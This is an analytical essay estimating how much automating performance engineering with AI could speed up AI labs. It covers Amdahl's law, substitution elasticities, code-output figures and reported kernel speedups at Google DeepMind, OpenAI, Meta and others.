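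In the middle case, the lab designs its own architectures and runs its own large clusters. The 14.5 person-years in that column, which the table rounds to 15%, come almost equally from the ten specialists and everybody else. The estimate is fragile because everybody else's hours are the hardest to observe. If researchers spent 10% of their time on speed instead of 5%, f would rise to 17.5%. Replacing five researchers with five more specialists would have about the same effect, but only that change would show up in a count of job titles.

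The high case, an f of 30%, is unlikely. If coding takes half of everyone's time, three-fifths of all coding would have to be performance engineering, which is hard to reconcile with how much staff say they use Claude for debugging and understanding code. The high case could hold at a lab with a very large chip budget and few researchers, especially if performance engineering includes work on clusters and data loading. It could also hold at a lab that was moving all its software to a new kind of chip that year.

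The middle estimate is a reasonable working figure, but the true share is more likely to be below it than above it. A share of 10%, which would cap the speedup at 1.11x, fits the evidence just as well. No published evidence suggests that the share is as high as the 50% needed to double a lab's pace.

### Why f differs as a lab grows

Some tuning work doesn't grow with a lab's headcount. A new architecture needs a fast version of each of its main kernels whether 50 researchers or 500 will use it. If the middle lab doubled its staff to 200 and its tuning rose only from 14.5 to 18 person-years, f would fall to 9%.

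A larger chip bill, however, justifies hiring more performance engineers. Suppose a lab's performance engineers find the easy savings first, so that each doubling of their number cuts the chip bill by a further 1.4%. Then n engineers save about 0.02 × ln(n) × C a year, where C is the yearly bill, and one more engineer saves about 0.02 × C/n. The lab should keep hiring until that saving falls to w, the yearly cost of an engineer, which happens at n = 0.02 × C/w. If an engineer costs $1 million a year, the lab should employ 40 with a chip bill of $2 billion and 120 with a bill of $6 billion.

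If the technical staff grew from 400 to 800 over the same period, f would rise from 10% to 15%, and the cap from 1.11 to 1.18. If the staff doubled but the chip bill stayed at $2 billion, f would drop to 5%. The constants are invented, but wherever savings get harder to find, the best number of performance engineers should grow with the chip bill, so f should rise at labs whose chip spending grows faster than their staff. Leading labs have been adding chips very quickly, which is a reason to take values above 15% seriously for them.

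### Why f can't be read off a lab that already uses AI

Once AI speeds up performance engineering, it takes up less of the staff's time. Call the new share f′. For the same mix of work as before, it is the tuning time that remains divided by the new total:

f′ = (f/s) / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 15% and s at 10, the staff spend 1.5 of 86.5 weeks on tuning, so f′ is 1.7%. An observer who mistook this for f would wrongly conclude that performance engineering had never been worth automating. But f′ does show how little the lab could gain by speeding up tuning further, since eliminating the last 1.5 weeks would make the lab only 1.018 times as fast as it already is.

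Rearranging the formula recovers the original share from the new one:

f = s × f′ / (1 − f′ + s × f′)

But the answer depends heavily on s. Suppose a lab timed its staff and found that they spent 4% of their hours on performance engineering. The original share would have been about 14% if s were 3.8, and about 29% if s were 10.

The calculation fails if staff do more tuning because it has become faster. In the earlier example, staff kept spending 15 weeks in every 100 on tuning after it became ten times faster. There f′ was 15%, and the formula would give f as 64% when it was actually 15%. Automation can lead to extra work in practice. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Adding those four years to the pre-automation total would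 count work that the lab would probably never have done without Claude. This was reliability work, but estimates for tuning can be distorted in the same way.

Automating other work increases performance engineering's share of the work that remains. Suppose coding takes 50 of the lab's 100 weeks, and 15 of those 50 are performance engineering. If AI makes the other 35 weeks of coding ten times faster, the total falls to 68.5 weeks, and performance engineering takes up 22% of it. Fully automating performance engineering at that point would make the lab 1.28 times as fast as it was just before, compared with 1.18 times if performance engineering had been automated first. The order therefore affects how much of the speedup is credited to performance engineering, even though the lab ends at 53.5 weeks, a total speedup of 1.87, either way. The speedup from automating performance engineering alone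 is measured against the lab before any automation, so it is 1.18.

Supervising AI also creates new work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week, so people build tools to monitor the agents instead. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that staff are also spending more time in meetings. Time spent checking agents that write kernels counts as performance engineering and lowers s, while time spent checking other agents adds to the remaining work. A lab that put all this checking in a separate category would underestimate f′ and overestimate s.

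## Does the cap hold if people can move to other work?

The caps from Amdahl's law, such as 1.18 for a 15% share, already assume that the engineers who used to tune kernels take on other work. But they also assume that each unit of research needs as much tuning as before. A lab that can get a kernel rewritten in an hour instead of a day will probably rewrite more kernels. If the extra rewrites are useful enough, the lab can exceed the cap.

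### A formula that lets the mix of work change

Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which allows one input to replace another to some degree. Kwa uses one to relate coding to everything else researchers do. The same formula works for performance engineering:

U = [f·s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher uplift, f is performance engineering's share of staff time before automation, and s is the task speedup. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much the lab changes its mix of work when one kind becomes faster. If performance engineering becomes s times faster, the lab does s^σ times as much of it relative to its other work.

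Inside the brackets, f·s^(σ−1) represents performance engineering. When σ is below 1, the exponent σ − 1 is negative, so this term shrinks towards zero as s grows. The 1 − f represents the other work, which still takes the same time per unit. The exponent outside the brackets converts the sum into the speedup U, which is 1 when s is 1. The formula assumes that staff divide their time as usefully as possible both before and after automation.

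When σ is 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes 1/(f/s + 1 − f), which is Amdahl's law. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where the outer exponent divides by zero, but it approaches s^f as σ approaches 1. This limit is the Cobb-Douglas case, and it has no cap because s^f keeps rising with s. For σ between 0 and 1, the performance engineering term shrinks toward zero as s grows, leaving a cap of (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)). With f at 10%, that cap is 1.11 at σ = 0, 1.23 at σ = 0.5 and 2.87 at σ = 0.9.

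The table uses an f of 10% and an s of 52, the factor by which Claude Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's training code. That is much higher than the evidence supports for a task speedup, so the table shows roughly the most that a change in the mix of work could add.

| σ | Uplift | Cap | Weeks of tuning per 100 weeks of staff time | Amount of tuning, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.2 | 1.1x |
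| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 0.6 | 3.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 7.9x |
| 1 | 1.48 | none | 10 | 52x |

At σ = 0, tuning that used to fill ten weeks takes about a day, and the lab has no use for more. The engineers spend the rest of their time on other work, and the lab does 11% more of everything. At σ = 0.5, staff tune for a week and a half and do nearly eight times as much tuning as before, including on slow scripts that nobody had time to speed up. Other work still gets most of the freed time and grows by 9%.

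At σ = 1, staff still spend 10 of every 100 weeks on tuning, and the whole gain comes from getting 52 times as much tuning done in that time. Above 1, people would move into tuning from other work. At σ = 2, they would spend 85 of every 100 weeks on it, which makes sense only if faster code can largely replace deciding what to run.

The gains can be small even without a cap. At σ = 1 with f at 10%, s would have to be 1,024 to double the lab's pace. With f at 15% and s at 3.8 (the value from the earlier example in which AI helps much more with some tuning than with the rest), the uplift is 1.12 at σ = 0, 1.16 at σ = 0.5 and 1.22 at σ = 1. If s is 10, the uplifts are 1.16, 1.24 and 1.41.

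### When people can't move

Amdahl's cap can also be too high. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models software as a chain of stages, in which people at each stage work on the output of the one before. In this model, suppose AI makes one stage's output unlimited while the human effort at later stages stays fixed. If σ is below 1, the gain is then at most (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)), where f is how heavily the later work depends on the automated stage. If a lab was dividing its time efficiently before automation, f is roughly the share of time it spent on that stage.

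With f at 15%, the caps are:

| σ | Everyone can move | Nobody can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 1 | none | none |

Amdahl's law gives the cap for a lab that needs different kinds of work in fixed proportions but can reassign everyone. A lab with a σ of 0.5 whose kernel engineers can do nothing else has the same cap.

Most labs are probably somewhere between the two columns. Suppose kernel engineers are half as productive as their colleagues when they move to other work. With fixed proportions, their 15 freed weeks then count as 7.5, and the cap falls from 1.18 to 92.5/85 = 1.09. Job descriptions at leading labs list overlapping skills for researchers and engineers, which should make moving easier. Moving is probably harder for kernel specialists, since few other jobs need what they know best.

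### Doing more work instead of finishing sooner

Under Gustafson's law, if staff go on spending a share f of their time on performance engineering after it becomes s times faster, the work they do, counted at the old rates, rises by a factor of

(1 − f) + f·s

With f at 10% and s at 52, this gives 6.1. The σ = 1 row of the first table describes the same behaviour, in which ten weeks go to tuning, 52 times as much tuning gets done, and the other work does not change. But its uplift is 1.48, because in the Cobb-Douglas formula each additional rewrite adds less than the one before.

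People at labs seem to respond to faster tools partly by doing more. Staff in Anthropic's survey reported a 50% gain in productivity, with slightly less time spent on each kind of task and considerably more output. A measure based on tasks or lines of code would count all the additional output, regardless of how useful it was.

METR (2026) tried to separate the two effects in a survey published in May, which asked people about "speed", the difference in how long tasks take, and "value", which depends on what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Speed can overstate the gain because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. An analysis of coding-agent transcripts that METR (2026) published in February gives the same reason for treating measured time savings as a soft upper limit on the real gain. People who spend a tenth of the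 time on the tasks they give to AI probably don't create ten times as much value.

### What eight times as much code implies

Nobody appears to have estimated σ for performance engineering, but there is evidence about coding as a whole. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July 2026, Kwa calculated the researcher uplift this implies, assuming that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If σ is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

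Nobody knows σ for coding either, but the uplift hardly depends on it if code output has grown about eightfold. If σ is low, researchers respond to faster coding by moving to other work, so they must code much faster per hour to have produced eight times as much code. If σ is high, they move into coding, so part of the additional code comes from longer hours and the speedup per hour must be smaller. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that as σ rises, the speedup per hour falls but the additional code is worth more, and the two effects on uplift nearly cancel out. The cancellation is a mathematical coincidence, and it is closest when output has grown by a factor of e², about 7.4.

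| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimate depends much more on coding's share of the time. With σ at 1, a 30% share would give an uplift of 1.87, and a 70% share would give 4.29. Kwa keeps the share at 50% throughout and says a fuller analysis should vary it.

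The eightfold increase in code output also counts against strict complementarity (σ = 0), which Amdahl's law assumes. Under strict complementarity, code output could at most double when coding takes half of researchers' time. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5, because lower values would require researchers to code more than 23 times faster and spend less than 17% of their time coding.

The argument assumes that researchers write only code worth their time. If three-quarters of the new lines added nothing, useful output would only have doubled, and σ = 0 would be possible again. Someone who already thinks code can't substitute for much else could conclude from the same figures that a lot of the code is waste.

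Demirer and colleagues offer evidence for that view. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing and managing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers added the more capable tools to simpler ones, and the figures are the cumulative effects of adopting all of them.

| Measure of output | Increase |
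|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Most of the increase disappears before the software reaches users. The researchers estimate a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. They also found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in total use of new apps. If σ were 0.25 at Anthropic, Kwa's equations would imply that staff code about 270 times faster and spend 1.5% of their time on it, which is hard to believe.

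Kwa's estimate lets researchers move their time freely between coding and everything else, while Demirer and colleagues hold people's effort at the later stages fixed. Many GitHub projects are also hobbies whose owners have no reason to publish more often, and a release can contain more features than it used to. An experiment script at a lab may run once and never need releasing. Even so, the GitHub data are a reason for caution about Kwa's method. Taking the square root of 17.3, as Kwa did with 8, would give an uplift of 4.2 for developers whose releases rose by 30%. The error is probably smaller for Anthropic's figure, because it counts merged code, which has passed the company's review.

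### The objections and the adjusted estimates

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa thinks three problems could plausibly bring the uplift below twofold.

AI may use more lines for the same job. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that let open-source developers use AI on only a random subset of their tasks. The ten developers who had tasks of both kinds wrote changes between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the eightfold increase in code per person at Anthropic to 4.4. There is some evidence that wordiness explains only part of the growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters, but newer models don't seem to be several times wordier than their predecessors.

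People also write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The CES formula already assumes that additional code is worth less, but the real drop in value may be steeper. Such code still has a minimum value if people spend their time sensibly. Someone who produces it 25 times faster than by hand should stop when an hour spent on it is worth less than an hour of other work, so code that would take an hour to write by hand should be worth at least 4% as much as an hour of that other work.

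However, people may not spend their time sensibly. Coding with AI can be fun, and managers can judge how much code someone has merged more easily than how good their ideas are. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that, so the result may apply less to Anthropic's staff, who have plenty of experience.

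AI probably also helps less with code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. For example, if low-stakes code took 70% of coding time before AI, the eightfold increase implies speedups of 13.8 for low-stakes code and 2.4 for high-stakes code, and an uplift of 2.39.

| Assumption about the eightfold increase | Uplift |
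|---|---|
| Every line counts the same, σ = 1 | 2.83 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.84 to 2.08 |
| Useful code rose only 2.5 times, σ = 1 | 1.58 |
| Every line counts the same, and other work is also 1.3 times faster | 3.22 |

The fourth row follows an objection Nate Rush made to a draft of Kwa's analysis. Rush suggests that code might be 1.5 times wordier and that about half of it might have very little value, leaving about 2.5 times as much real code. Redwood Research used a different method and reached almost the same uplift as this row, with a low-confidence guess of 1.55 for Anthropic's staff overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. The evidence for mid-2026 seems to best support an uplift between 1.5 and 2.5, with the lower half of that range more likely given the GitHub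 results.

### Forty-five times as much code

A later figure is a harder test of the method. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), quoting the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September 2026 as in 2024. Code per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so this baseline is close to the one Kwa used. Code per engineer therefore appears to have risen more than fivefold in a single quarter.

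Taking the square root gives an uplift of 6.7. But 45 is far from 7.4, where the cancellation works, so the answer now depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

None of these rows is easy to believe. In July Kwa treated 23 as about the highest plausible coding speedup, and staying within that limit would now require engineers to spend nearly all their time coding. Models have improved since then, and an engineer directing many agents can produce an enormous amount of code in an hour. But the engineer can't read most of it, which weakens the assumption that a line is worth as much as in 2024.

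Anthropic's statements don't fit an uplift of 6.7 either. With Redwood Research's formula, that uplift would make overall AI progress about 2.2 times as fast, above the doubling that the company uses as its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But Europa Press quotes Anthropic as saying that it might soon reach the threshold because of what it expects from future models, not because of current ones. For the uplift to have stayed at the 2.83 that Kwa calculated for the spring, 37 of every 45 lines would have to add nothing.

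Part of the jump may come from how Anthropic counts. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus doesn't specify whether a "contribution" is a line, an edit or a set of changes, or how much of the code goes into use without human edits. The earlier figure covered merged code per active contributor, while the later one covers code contributed per engineer. If agents now open, review and merge changes with little human involvement, the total could rise fivefold while research speeds up only slightly.

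Lines of code were a doubtful measure long before AI. DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"* retells a probably apocryphal story in which IBM measured its share of a joint project by the lines it had written, while Microsoft was prouder of the code it had restructured. The eightfold figure is still useful, because people wrote or reviewed much of that code and the corrections are small enough to estimate. With the 45-fold figure, the corrections matter more than the count. That figure shows that writing code no longer holds Anthropic back, but gives little idea of how much faster its research goes.

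### From all coding to performance engineering

Performance engineering differs from other coding in ways that push σ in both directions. Code for a new experiment can lead to a new result, while a faster version of existing code produces the same result in less chip time, so its value depends on what the lab does with the time saved. Hardware also limits the possible speedup. A kernel that already reaches 60% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most 1.67 times faster, however many agents work on it. Experts have spent years optimizing the kernels for training and serving large language models, so a lab that automated only this work would probably have a σ near zero.

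Experiment code leaves more room for extra tuning. Suppose an engineer costs a lab $20,000 a week, and a week of tuning would cut an experiment's $50,000 chip bill by a quarter. The $12,500 saved is less than the engineer's time costs, so the experiment runs untuned. If AI cuts the week to half a day, the tuning costs about $2,000 of staff time and becomes worthwhile. A lab may have hundreds of such scripts, and tuning them pushes σ above zero. But each script saves less than the kernels engineers were already tuning, because the lab chose the kernels with the largest savings first.

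Evidence from line counts applies especially poorly to performance engineering. Tuning often means deleting code or changing a single setting, and a kernel that runs twice as fast may be no longer than the old one. Kwa's argument against σ = 0 is therefore inconclusive for performance engineering, even if it is right about coding in general. A lab could produce eight times as much code, nearly all of it for new experiments and internal tools, while needing only slightly more tuning.

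The uplift itself doesn't carry over to performance engineering alone either. An uplift of 2 from all coding agents includes time saved on debugging, data processing and the other tasks that make up half or more of coding. If performance engineering was 15% of staff time, an uplift of 2 from automating it alone would need a task speedup of about 100 at σ = 1, and no speedup would be enough at σ = 0.5.

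A lab could estimate its own σ from staff hours. Under the formula, AI multiplies the ratio of tuning time to other time by s^(σ−1). If tuning took 15% of staff time before AI and s is 10, it would now take 1.7% at σ = 0, 5.3% at σ = 0.5 and still 15% at σ = 1. A lab whose staff now spent 5% of their time on tuning would have a σ of about 0.47 and an uplift of about 1.23. The estimate would be too high if engineers were still tuning from habit, and too low if they had stopped because managers needed them elsewhere.

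## How many more experiments do faster kernels allow?

Performance engineering saves staff time, and it also saves chip time whenever the faster code runs. Effective compute is chip time adjusted for how efficiently the code uses it, so a lab whose programs all run twice as fast has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips. The cap of 1.18 for a 15% share leaves out this gain because it counts only staff hours.

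By Amdahl's law, if a kernel takes up a share k of an experiment's running time and becomes r times faster, the whole experiment runs 1/((1 − k) + k/r) times as fast. For example, if a 100-hour experiment spends 40 hours in one kernel and AI doubles that kernel's speed, the experiment takes 80 hours. Chips that used to complete 100 such experiments a month can then complete 125.

The lab gets those 25 extra experiments only if its researchers have 25 more worth running. It also has to spend the freed chip time on experiments rather than on a larger final training run or on customers.

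### A 23% faster kernel and a 1% shorter run

The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the better programs go into the prompts for the next round. That May, Google DeepMind announced that the agent had found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training code into smaller pieces. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

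Those two numbers let us calculate k, the kernel's share of the run. If the kernel's running time fell by 23%, then 0.23 × k = 0.01, and k is 4.3%. If its speed rose by 23%, its running time fell by only 18.7%, and k is 5.3%. The announcement fits either reading, but Alexander Novikov of Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that the "practical running time" had improved by 23%, which favours the lower figure. Rounding matters more than this ambiguity, because a saving of "1%" could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts k between about 2% and 8%.

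If each run takes 1% less time, the same chips can do about 1% more runs. Even if the kernel had taken no time, they could have done only about 5% more. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%, but Google DeepMind did not report the effect on a whole run. If attention took 20% of a run's time, the full speedup would make the run about 5% faster.

Small savings can still be worth a lot of money. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, so a 1% saving would be worth $89 million. That would pay for many engineers, but it would hardly change the number of experiments Anthropic could run.

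### Production results since then

OpenAI has published larger gains for serving models to users. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously rewrote the company's production kernels. Together with the model's other kernel improvements, this cut the total cost of serving by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a small model that predicts the next few words so that the large one only has to check them. This made text generation more than 15% more efficient. According to the newsletter Natural 20, GPT-5.5 had earlier written new rules for spreading requests across OpenAI's GPUs, which made text generation more than 20% faster.

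Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* directly compares kernels written by agents with a megakernel written by human experts. A megakernel puts all the steps a model takes to produce its next output into one GPU program. On Nvidia's B200 chip, the agents' kernels ran a small Llama model at 2,118 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 1,649 for the company's hand-written megakernel.

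Google DeepMind's customers have had bigger speedups. The company's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, got about a fourfold speedup in training and running models of the forces between atoms.

| Code | Reported result | Work from the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini training, one kernel | 1% less time | 1.01x |
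| Google's data centres, job scheduling | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | 1.007x |
| OpenAI serving, load balancing | over 20% faster | 1.2x |
| OpenAI serving, kernels | 20% lower cost | 1.25x |
| OpenAI serving, draft model | over 15% more efficient | 1.15x |
| Together AI, small Llama model | 28% faster | 1.28x |
| Klarna, model training | twice as fast | 2x |
| Schrödinger, training and running models | about four times as fast | 4x |

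The arithmetic used for the Gemini kernel also gives a rough estimate of how much of the serving cost OpenAI's kernels accounted for. The share must have been at least 20%, because speeding them up saved 20%. If the rewriting made them 1.5 times faster on average, the share was 60%. AlphaEvolve improved one kernel, while OpenAI's model worked on the whole set, which probably explains most of the difference between the 1% and 20% savings.

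The 20% is harder to reconcile with the results of Oliaro and colleagues, whose agents only came within 6% of the production kernels for serving language models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 specifically to write kernels in two GPU languages that OpenAI maintains, and could measure the results on its own traffic. OpenAI's existing kernels may also have had more room for improvement than the public ones.

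How much a serving gain helps research depends on how labs divide their chips between the two. Most of Anthropic's compute bill went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. If serving takes 30% of the chips and becomes 1.25 times as efficient, it frees 6% of all the chips. Giving these to research would raise its share from 70% to 76%, or 1.09 times as many chips. But OpenAI says demand is growing faster than capacity, so customers may well take the freed chips first. Some of the gain reaches research directly, because labs also generate a lot of text when they test models, train them by reinforcement learning and run their own agents.

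### What limits further gains

The chip's peak speed limits whole training runs as well as single kernels. Model FLOPs utilisation is the arithmetic a training job needs as a percentage of what its chips could do at peak speed in the same time. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI was getting about 11%. A researcher at a rival firm called 11% appallingly low but said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google.

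At 40% utilisation, better code for the same arithmetic can make training at most 2.5 times as fast. A lab at 11% could become 3.6 times as fast just by catching up with the others at 40%. But xAI's low utilisation seems to come mostly from outside the kernels. Wccftech attributes it to bottlenecks in the data supply and immature software for distributing work across chips.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how a lab might spend 100 hours of chip time. These numbers give a utilisation of 34% before the improvements and 43% after, which is close to the reported range.

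| Where the time goes | Hours before | Speedup | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, at 75% of the chip's peak | 45 | 1.1x | 41 |
| Other kernels | 20 | 2x | 10 |
| Exchanging results between chips | 20 | 1.25x | 16 |
| Crashes, restarts and waiting for data | 15 | 1.25x | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 1.27x | 79 |

Matrix multiplication takes the most time but has the least room for improvement. Even a kernel that ran at the chip's peak speed would save only about 11 hours, for an overall speedup of 1.13.

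The other kernels are mostly limited by memory speed. Adding two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices requires moving as much data as multiplying them, and moving that data takes an H100 at least 0.029 milliseconds. The additions would take about a hundredth of that, so faster arithmetic would not help, but merging the addition with the preceding step would. OpenAI lists excess memory movement, synchronisation and poor data layouts as reasons GPUs sit idle even when each operation is fast.

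Network traffic can make the formula overestimate the speedup. Suppose the arithmetic in each training step takes 60 milliseconds, the exchange of results between chips takes 50, and the two overlap completely, so the step takes 60. If AI makes the arithmetic twice as fast, the step still takes 50 milliseconds because the chips have to wait for the network. The speedup is 1.2 rather than 2, and further work on the kernels won't increase it until somebody reduces the traffic.

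Chips also stand idle for reasons unrelated to code. The Information describes training as "bursty", with spikes in use followed by quieter periods while researchers study results and decide what to try next. Faster kernels make those quiet periods longer unless researchers have more experiments ready.

At a lab with a long queue, a small speedup can shorten waits much more than it shortens the jobs themselves. If the cluster is modeled as a single machine that is busy 90% of the time, with jobs that arrive at random and take a day on average, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nine days. If the jobs run 1.1 times as fast, the wait falls to about four days. Researchers would probably respond by submitting more jobs until the queue was long again, so the lab would run 1.1 times as many experiments without shorter waits.

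### Well-tuned code and everything else

Google, OpenAI and Together AI gained 1% to 28% on code that experts had already worked on. Klarna and Schrödinger probably started from code that had received less attention.

Meta has both kinds of code. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, describes an agent that writes kernels for the company's ad-ranking models. Matrix multiplication has mature libraries, but these models also use more than 200 operations that prepare the data, and an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one kind of chip. Meta had more than 8,000 kernels in the GPU language Triton alone. The agent cut the work from weeks to hours and produced kernels up to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) covers a related system that tunes Meta's kernels for training on AMD chips. It succeeded on more than 80%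 of the dozens of production kernels Meta tried it on.

Research code at an AI lab probably has a similar long tail of untuned code, including one-off analysis scripts, unusual architectures and small models trained for a single test. Anthropic's 52x average speedup was on code for training a small model, which shows how much faster untuned code can get. But a lab can't expect anything like this across all its experiments, because most of the scripts that remain untuned use little compute. Many experiments also use the same training library as the largest runs, because researchers want the results to carry over. If 80% of experiment time is spent in library code that can't get any faster, making the other 20% infinitely fast gives an overall speedup of only 1.25x.

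A new kind of chip is the exception, because nearly all of a lab's code is untuned for it when it arrives. *AMD GPUs go brrr* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes AMD GPUs' performance as "locked away" from AI developers for lack of mature software. That is changing quickly. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude got prompt processing for one model working on the MI355X in about three days, instead of up to 12 months, and wrote almost all the kernels itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal serving software running on AMD hardware.

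Prompt processing is only half of serving a model, and training on the new AMD chips would be harder. Still, if the chips added 10% to a lab's computing capacity and the software was ready six months sooner, the lab would have 5% more compute that year.

### One gain or a steady stream

An improved kernel raises the number of experiments a lab can run each month for as long as the lab uses it, but doesn't make that number grow any faster afterwards. For a lab whose chip time doubles every year, a single 1.25x gain is like receiving the next four months' chips early. If later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones, that fixed advantage also adds less and less progress.

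For a lasting acceleration, code must keep getting faster each year, and by more than human engineers would have managed. Suppose engineers alone would make a lab's code 1.2 times as fast every year, and AI raises that to 1.4. The code would then be 1.17 times as fast as it would have been without AI after one year, and 1.59 times as fast after three. But at 1.4 times a year, a lab that started at 40% utilisation would reach the chip's peak in less than three years. After that, it could only continue by changing the chips or the models.

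OpenAI's load balancing, kernel and draft-model improvements multiply to about 1.7x, all within a few months, and OpenAI expects the pace of such work to increase. But each gain came from a different part of the system, so they don't show that a lab can keep finding savings in the same part. Together AI's agents did find another 28% in code that its experts had tuned by hand. However, that test used a model with only a billion parameters, and the overhead between kernels takes up a larger share of the time on small models than on large ones.

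Meta says a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes the existing tuning obsolete. Suppose that with each generation, engineers take six months to steadily improve their code from 70% to 100% of its eventual speed, then use it for another year. Over the 18 months, the code runs at an average of 95% of its eventual speed. An AI that tuned everything on the first day would give the lab 1.05 times as much effective compute in every generation, but this gain wouldn't compound from one generation to the next.

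### Which ideas get a fair test

Kernels also affect which ideas researchers keep. Suppose a new architecture reaches the same quality as the old one with 20% less arithmetic, but the old one has expert-written kernels and the new one has first-draft kernels that reach half the utilisation. The new model takes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times as long to train. A researcher who compares quality per GPU-hour will drop it, although with equally good kernels it would have trained in 20% less time.

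Careful researchers avoid part of this problem by counting arithmetic operations instead of hours. But this introduces the opposite error of favoring ideas that need little arithmetic and so much memory traffic that no amount of tuning will make them fast. Often researchers can only tell whether an idea is bad or just badly implemented by writing a good kernel for it.

At Meta, a missing kernel can stop a model from launching, even if the operation involves hardly any arithmetic. If an operation that prepares the data has no version for the accelerator, Meta has to run it on separate CPU servers. In one case this raised the 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, from 61 to 97 milliseconds. The ads system has to respond in under 100 milliseconds.

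When each kernel takes weeks of expert time, a lab has to guess which ideas deserve one. If two of 20 candidate architectures are good and the lab has enough engineers to tune three, choosing at random would miss both good ones 72% of the time. Researchers choose better than chance, but their early evidence comes from slow, untuned versions. If AI can write kernels for all 20 in a week, the lab no longer has to guess. This improves the experiments without adding more of them, so a multiplier for effective compute doesn't include it.

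### A low, a middle and a high multiplier

The estimates below divide the chip time used for experiments into well-tuned code and everything else. They cover the total gain from automating performance engineering over a year or two. The last row is rounded to the nearest 0.05.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chip time in well-tuned code | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Speedup of that code | 1.02x | 1.15x | 1.4x |
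| Speedup of other code | 1.5x | 2x | 4x |
| Effective compute | 1.05x | 1.25x | 1.9x |

The low case takes its 1.02 from Google's training and scheduling results of 2025, and AI has become much better at this work since. The middle case assumes that training code yields somewhat less than the 1.25x OpenAI got from its serving kernels, because training chips spend more time waiting for one another. This case would raise a lab's utilisation from 35% to about 44%, roughly where Meta and Google are said to be already. The high case assumes a gain on mature code nearly as large as the combined gain from OpenAI's kernels and draft model, and a gain on the rest as large as Schrödinger's. It would take a lab from 40% utilisation to 76%, far above any reported figure, so it is plausible only for a lab that starts at about 25% or lower.

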